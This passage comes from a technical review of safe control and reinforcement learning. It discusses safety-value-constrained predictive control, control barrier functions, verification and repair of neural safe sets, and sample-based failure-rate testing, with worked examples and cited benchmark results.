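| Half-cheetah with speed limit | 2,238 (0.00) | 1,152 (0.00) | 2,296 (0.36) |
| Walker with speed limit | 2,057 (0.02) | 576 (0.21) | 1,178 (1.52) |

JointSAC and the filter each had an average cost of 0.00 on seven of the 11 tasks. They differed mainly in return, which was higher for JointSAC on every task except the pendulum. This supports learning safety and the task together, at least compared with using a filter that intervenes only at the last moment. In a separate test with M between 200 and 2,000, larger values generally raised the return, but the highest made training unstable for the walker.

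### Constraining the end of each plan

Model predictive control plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first one or few, and then plans again from the new state. A plan can avoid failure throughout and still end in an unviable state. For example, if the braking car starts 65 m from the wall at 20 m/s, a two-second plan that holds its speed ends 25 m from the wall, too close to stop.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control*, require the last state of every plan to have a safety value of at least zero:

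minimise the cost of the next h steps, with g ≥ 0 along the way and V(x_h) ≥ 0 at the end

For the car, V starts at 25, falls by 20 per second at full speed, and stays constant under full braking. A plan can therefore hold full speed for at most 1.25 s and must brake fully for the remaining 0.75 s.

If V is exact and the car starts in the kernel, an acceptable plan always exists. After the car carries out the first few actions of a plan, the remaining actions still lead to a state in the kernel. From that state, further actions can keep the car in the kernel, and adding them gives a new full-length plan. This guarantees safety for any planning horizon, but not the best long-term performance, because each plan minimises the cost only over its own horizon.

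Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that carried a heavy load past an obstacle with reduced motor torque. A network trained with DeepReach supplied V for the 14 state variables. The filter used the same network to correct the plain planner's actions. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials that had no collision.

| Steps planned ahead | Plain planner | Safety value at the end | Plain planner with filter |
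|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53 | 80 | 80 |
| 8 | 70 | 81 | 83 |
| 10 | 81 | 84 | 88 |
| 12 | 83 | 84 | 90 |
| 15 | 84 | 88 | 82 |

The constraint helped most when the planning horizon was short. It was no safer than the filter overall, although it kept the arm further from the obstacle. On a real arm, the method avoided a virtual obstacle in eight of ten trials, compared with four for the filter and three for the plain planner. With so few trials, the difference from the filter could easily be due to chance.

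Wang and colleagues list several reasons why the theoretical guarantee fails in practice:

- The learned V has errors, so the system may be unable to stay in the set that it labels safe.
- The planning problem is non-convex, and the solver may return a plan that breaks a constraint.
- The learned V can change sharply between nearby states, which makes the end constraint hard for a gradient-based solver to meet.
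- Raising the cut-off for V to allow for errors tightens the constraint and can make the solver unstable.

The solver caused more failures than the boundary of the learned set did. In 72 of the 83 simulated failures, the solver first returned a plan that did not meet the end constraint while the arm was still in a state that the network labelled safe. Based on the feasibility proof, the system could then finish the last acceptable plan and switch to the safest controller, though the reliability of this fallback would still depend on V.

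### What each design needs to know

All of these designs except predictive control can learn from trials without equations of motion. The table also shows which errors can make each one unsafe.

| Design | Knowledge of the dynamics | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability-constrained learning | Trials of a deterministic system | Overestimating S, which lets the multiplier fall |
| RESPO | Trials, with or without randomness | Underestimating future violations |
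| Epigraph form | A deterministic simulator that can start from many states | Predicting too small a budget |
| Joint update | Trials, with an adversary if the controller must resist disturbances | Giving a positive Y to an action that leaves the kernel |
| Predictive control with a safety value | A model of the motion, with slopes, at every step of operation | Overestimating V at the end of a plan, or an inaccurate model |

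The error each design can tolerate depends partly on the scale of the margins. In the epigraph example, the correct budget is 3, and the robot avoids the shortcut as long as its budget is above 2. If the shortcut's margin were −0.01 instead of −1, the robot would cross the drop even with a budget of 2.98. Multiplying all margins by 100 would restore the original tolerance. The scale has no effect when the budget is exact, but a designer who relies on a predicted budget has to choose the scale carefully.

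In the joint update, raising the scale M reduces needless caution, but it also lets a smaller error in the safety network make an unsafe action look attractive. Suppose γ = 0.9 and R = 1, and the network gives an unsafe action an unscaled safety value of +0.1 when the correct value is negative. With M = 10, Y is 1, so the action's Q can be at most 1. With M = 200, Y is 20, which is more than any controller could earn, so the cap has no effect.

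## How can a learned safe set be checked?

A network that overestimates the safety of the wrong states can make any of these designs unsafe. Before relying on a learned safe set, a designer can try to prove that it is valid or test it on samples. Neither approach requires the viability kernel, because a safe set does not have to be the largest possible one. A claimed safe set S only has to meet two conditions:

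- S contains no failure states.
- From every state in S, some action leads to a state in S.

Control engineers call a set that meets the second condition control invariant. If S meets both conditions, a controller that always takes such an action keeps the system in S forever and never fails. Every state in S is therefore viable, so S is part of the kernel.

### Why a set of viable states can fail the test

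The converse is false. Suppose a trolley on a track from 0 to 4 m must move exactly 1 m left or right at each step, and fails if it leaves the track. Every position on the track is viable, because the trolley can always move in one direction and then back.

Now suppose the claimed safe set is the range from 1 to 2.5 m. From 1.8 m, the trolley can only reach 0.8 or 2.8 m, and both are outside the range. The same is true at every position between 1.5 and 2 m: either move takes the trolley out of the range. A filter that allows only actions ending in the claimed set would reject both moves there, although the trolley is in no danger. Extending the range to 3 m solves the problem, because the trolley can then stay inside it by moving right from any position up to 2 m and left from any position beyond 2 m.

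Removing states from a valid set can make it invalid. A designer who raises the cut-off of a learned safety function to be cautious therefore has to check the smaller set again.

### Control barrier functions

Designers usually describe a safe set by a function h that is at least zero inside the set and negative outside. It is a control barrier function if, for some α above 0 and at most 1,

h(x) < 0 in every failure state

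max over a of h(f(x, a)) ≥ (1 − α) h(x) wherever h(x) ≥ 0

The filter for the race cars used the second inequality to limit each action. With α = 1, the inequality only requires the next state to be in the set, which is control invariance. In continuous time, the corresponding condition limits the rate at which h falls:

max over a of ∇h(x) · f(x, a) ≥ −α h(x)

The exact safety value function meets the discrete condition for every α, because some action always keeps it from falling. Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) proved in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions* that, for deterministic systems, an ordinary reinforcement learning value function can also be a control barrier function with a suitable reward. The reward is 1 for every step without a failure, and the episode ends at the first failure. A viable state then has a value of 1/(1 − γ), and a state that must fail within k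 steps has a value of at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99 and a time to failure of at most 10 steps, viable states are worth 100 and unviable ones at most 9.6. Subtracting any R above 9.6 and up to 100 gives a control barrier function. The proof extends to a learned value function if its error is below some ε in every state, where

ε < γ^(T_f) / (2(1 − γ))

The limit is 45.2 in this example, although the paper gives about 47. A continuous network cannot meet this limit, which Tan and colleagues describe as very permissive, if the states form a continuum containing both viable and unviable ones. The obstacle is the jump at the kernel's boundary, as in the uniform error test for penalised values. The jump here is at least 90.4, twice the limit. The learned function may still be a valid control barrier function, but the designer has to check the two conditions on the function itself.

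### Checking the conditions on sampled states

Tan and colleagues checked a learned safe set for a cart balancing a pole, using two measures on sampled states. Validity is the share of states that violate neither condition. Coverage is the share where h is at least zero, which measures the size of the claimed set.

An ordinary deep Q-network kept the pole up for an average of 493 steps out of a possible 500, but its validity was only 48 per cent. Return is a poor guide to whether a value function can serve as a safety filter, because a controller can balance the pole well near the upright position while its network is badly wrong elsewhere. Limiting the network's output to the range of possible values raised validity to 75 per cent but reduced coverage from 77 to 48 per cent.

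Validity can also be misleading, because states outside the claimed set pass automatically. If the set covers 10 per cent of all states and half of the states in it violate a condition, validity is still 95 per cent. The ordinary network's violations amount to about two thirds of the states it labelled safe, assuming both measures used the same sample.

The best version also learned from examples of failure states and reached a validity of almost 100 per cent. Some episodes still ended in failure when it filtered random actions. A few invalid states are enough to cause such failures if trajectories lead to them.

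### Proving the conditions piece by piece

A proof has to cover every state, including those between the samples. The usual method is to divide the state space into pieces, calculate bounds on the network and the dynamics over each piece, and split any piece whose bounds are too loose.

Suppose a position x follows

next x = 1.5x + a, with a between −0.6 and 0.6

and the system fails if x goes beyond −1 or 1. The claimed safe set comes from a small network with two ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and replace negative ones with zero:

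h(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

The function h is at least zero exactly when x is between −1 and 1. To prove invariance, we can choose the action a = −0.6x and show that h is at least zero in the next state. By symmetry, we only need to check x from 0 to 1.

Over this whole range, 1.5x lies between 0 and 1.5, and −0.6x between −0.6 and 0. Adding these bounds puts the next x between −0.6 and 1.5. The two units are then at most 1.5 and 0.6, so h is at least 1 − 1.5 − 0.6 = −1.1. This proves nothing, so we split the range:

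| Range of x | Bounds on next x | Lower bound on next h | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −0.6 to 1.5 | −1.1 | Split |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.3 to 0.75 | −0.05 | Split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.15 to 1.2 | −0.2 | Split |
| 0 to 0.25 | −0.15 to 0.375 | 0.475 | Proved |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.075 to 0.6 | 0.4 | Proved |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.3 to 0.825 | 0.175 | Proved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.525 to 1.05 | −0.05 | Split |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | 0.6 to 0.8625 | 0.1375 | Proved |
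| 0.875 to 1 | 0.7125 to 0.975 | 0.025 | Proved |

The five proved pieces cover the whole range. The smallest are near x = 1, where the system has the least room for error.

The first bound was loose because it let the two occurrences of x vary separately. Linear bounds keep x as a variable, so 1.5x − 0.6x combines into 0.9x, which immediately shows that h is at least 0.1 in the next state. Real networks have curved parts that no linear bound matches exactly, so checking them still requires some splitting.

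Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, apply linear bounds to the continuous-time condition, which contains products of the network's slopes and the system's speeds. If a slope p is at least p₀ and a speed q is at least q₀, then (p − p₀)(q − q₀) cannot be negative, so

pq ≥ p₀q + q₀p − p₀q₀

The right-hand side has no product of unknowns, and linear bounds on p and q turn it into a linear bound in x. The method bounds the dynamics with a linear approximation plus a guaranteed error bound. The actions enter the equations linearly, so only their upper and lower limits matter. For each piece, the method proves the condition, finds a violation, or splits the piece along its longest edge.

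The verifier checked networks for all six benchmarks successfully on an NVIDIA GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card. Four of the networks had two hidden layers of 64 units each. Of these four, the fastest to verify took 1.7 s and required 1,432 pieces, while the slowest took 36 minutes and required about three million. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 s, so the system can matter more than the size of the network. dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas, finished on only two of the benchmarks, where it took more than 300 times as long as the verifier.

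These networks used smooth tanh units, although the published code also handles ReLU.

### Using the structure of ReLU networks

A ReLU network divides the state space into regions and is exactly linear in each. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, use this to check a system whose controller is already fixed. A continuous trajectory can leave the claimed set only by crossing its boundary, so the check only needs the regions that contain part of the boundary. If w is the network's slope in such a region, the set is invariant exactly when

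w · f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point in every one of these regions. In other words, the motion must never point out of the set. This shortcut is not available in discrete time, where a single step can jump across the boundary from well inside the set.

To find the boundary, the algorithm picks one point with positive h and one with negative h and repeatedly halves the segment between them. It then moves from region to neighbouring region, which covers the whole boundary if the boundary is connected. In each region, an optimiser searches for a point that violates the condition. If it finds none, dReal tries to prove that none exists, except in linear systems, where the optimiser's answer is exact.

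Ren and colleagues checked 24 networks this way. They verified 17 and proved the other seven invalid. The table gives the shortest and longest running times for each system.

| State variables | Fastest: hidden units | Fastest: time | Slowest: hidden units | Slowest: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 | 3.9 s | 96 + 96 | 13 minutes |
| 3 | 32 | 5.3 s | 96 + 96 | 5.5 hours |
| 4 (linear system) | 8 + 8 | 7.8 s | 24 + 24 | 6.3 hours |
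| 6 | 8 + 8 | 5.8 minutes | 12 + 12 | 8.6 hours |

Checking a network with six state variables and only 24 hidden units took the computer most of a working day. This method is far from able to check the 40- and 80-dimensional safety networks described earlier.

### Repairing an invalid network

A violation found during verification can become a training example. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) repairs a ReLU network q(x, a) that scores each action a in state x, with scores of at most 0 counting as safe. The network must not give any action a safe score in a failure state. If it gives an action a safe score, it must also give one to at least one action in the next state.

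The second condition is hard to check because the program must search for a state and, within that search, check that every possible next action fails. The program therefore trains a second ReLU network to propose the next action, then looks for a state and action after which the proposed next action has an unsafe score. Integer programming can do this search exactly, using one yes-or-no variable for each ReLU unit. If none exists, the safe set is valid.

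If the program finds an apparent counterexample, the set may still be valid, because the second network may have overlooked a safe action. An earlier method changed q anyway, which shrank the safe set unnecessarily. Chung and Kousik first search all actions in the next state. If any action has a safe score, they retrain only the second network. Otherwise, they retrain q to score the original action as less safe and the best next action as safer.

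The repair method was tested on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the controller chooses the acceleration. The network q had one hidden layer of 64 units. The method produced a verified set three times as large as the earlier method's, in 113 rounds of retraining instead of 444. It is not guaranteed to succeed in general, because correcting one violation can create another.

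### Controllers that cannot leave the set

Once the set is valid, Chung and Kousik build it into the controller. An ordinary network proposes an action. If that action would take the system out of the set, a final layer replaces it with an allowed one. The allowed actions can form several separate groups, so another network estimates which group is nearest, and the final layer moves the action to the closest point in that group. A bad estimate can reduce performance but not safety. Because the controller is safe whatever its weights are, it can be trained mainly for the task.

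This design also solves the problem with the constant-speed controller, for which no finite penalty was enough. A final layer that allows only zero speed at x = 1 would let the controller move at full speed until it reached that point and earn 0.632, the most any controller can earn.

In a test with an explicitly given safe set, a controller with the final layer had a task error of 0.3, compared with 0.8 for one trained freely and then repaired. Without any safety constraint, the error was almost zero.

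The method needs a valid set to start from. The researchers ran 3,000 ten-step trajectories with each of three versions of q. The two verified versions produced no violations. With the unverified version, 20 trajectories entered the failure set. In another test of the same runs, the controller ran out of allowed actions in five trajectories.

### Certified regions of attraction

A region of attraction is a set of states from which the system settles at a target. Settling at a target is a stricter requirement than avoiding failure, so a safe region of attraction can be much smaller than the viability kernel. In *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems*, Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu (2026) certify such regions for systems with a fixed controller and bounded disturbances.

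One method starts with a small ellipse around the target that classical analysis has already shown to be safe. It then trains a network W that is low near the target and rises towards 1 at the edge of the region. A verifier must prove that, between two levels of W, every step lowers W by at least a fixed amount and keeps the state within its limits, whatever the disturbance. If this holds, the system reaches the lower level, which lies inside a verified ellipse, after a limited number of steps.

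The examples had two or three state variables, and the networks had two hidden layers of 20 or 30 tanh units. Training took four to eleven minutes. Verification with all disturbances took 20 to 43 s on an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre graphics card. In two of three examples, the verifier could not certify any region for networks trained without disturbances.

In *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (April 2026), Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu let the controller choose its actions freely. Data generation and training took about 5 minutes for a two-dimensional system and 15 minutes for a three-dimensional one. The resulting regions are estimates, because the researchers checked them only on a grid of points and left formal verification for later work.

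A grid check can become a proof if the designer knows how quickly the condition can change between points. In the example with next x = 0.9x, the next value of h changes by at most 0.9 per unit of x. With grid points 0.1 apart, every state is within 0.05 of one, so the next value of h can be at most 0.045 lower than at the nearest point. Its lowest value on the grid is 0.1, so it is at least 0.055 between points too. This takes 11 points for one variable, but the same spacing would take about 1.8 million for six.

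### Testing sampled trajectories

When a proof is too expensive, a designer can run the controller from randomly chosen starting states and count failures. As noted earlier, it takes about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate above 0.1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The general limit for N independent runs comes from setting the chance of no failures, (1 − q)ᴺ, to 5 per cent and solving for the failure rate q:

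q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. The limit does not depend on the number of state variables or the network's size, so the test is as easy to interpret for a humanoid robot as for a trolley.

A failure rate estimated from sampled runs depends on how long the runs last. Chung and Kousik's 3,000 trajectories lasted ten steps each, so on their own they support a failure rate below 0.1 per cent per ten steps. If every ten-step stretch independently carried a 0.1 per cent risk, about 10 per cent of 1,000-step runs would fail. For the two verified networks, the proof also covers the later steps.

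The designer must also fix the controller before the test. If they instead test 20 controllers that each fail in 0.1 per cent of runs, each has a 5 per cent chance of having no failures in 3,000 runs, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes this way. Keeping that second chance below 5 per cent takes about 6,000 runs per controller.

A designer can also use samples to set the cut-off of a learned safety function. The designer runs a fixed controller from N random states, notes which runs fail, and sets the cut-off at the highest safety value among the failing states, so that only states above it count as safe. A new state drawn the same way is no more likely than any of the N others to be the failing state with the highest value. The average chance that it fails and still lies above the cut-off is therefore at most 1/(N + 1). This is a simple case of conformal prediction,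 which uses the ranking of past errors to bound the chance of future ones.

Scenario optimisation treats each sample as a constraint and gives a limit on how often a solution that satisfies all of them will violate a new one. The limit applies to the particular cut-off that the designer obtained. With one adjustable number, such as the cut-off, the limit is again about 3/N at 95 per cent confidence. With ten adjustable numbers in a convex problem, a limit of 0.1 per cent requires about 15,700 samples, compared with 3,000 for one. Training a network is not a convex problem, so the designer should train it first and then use new samples to set the cut-off.

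Both limits apply to the share of all sampled states that are labelled safe but fail. As with the quadrotor, this share can understate the risk of failure from a state labelled safe. Sampling new test states only from the set claimed to be safe measures that risk directly.

### What each check assumes about the dynamics

| Check | Dynamics | Controller |
|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | Known continuous-time equations in which actions enter linearly | Any action within the limits |
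| Ren and colleagues | Known continuous-time equations without disturbances | Fixed |
| Chung and Kousik | An exact discrete-time model made of linear pieces | Any action within the limits |
| Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu | A known discrete-time model with bounded disturbances | Fixed |
| Tan and colleagues | A deterministic simulator that can start from any sampled state | Any action |
| Sampled trajectories | No equations, but independent runs under the conditions of use | Fixed |

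A formal proof and a simulator test both apply to the model, which differs from the real machine. Testing the machine itself avoids this problem, but 3,000 one-minute runs take 50 hours, and any failure may damage the machine.

A proof that leaves a margin can allow for limited error in the model. In the worked example, the table shows that h is at least 0.025 after every step. Since h changes by no more than x does, the set remains invariant if the real position differs from the predicted one by up to 0.025 per step. The linear bound raises this tolerance to 0.1 for the same network and controller.
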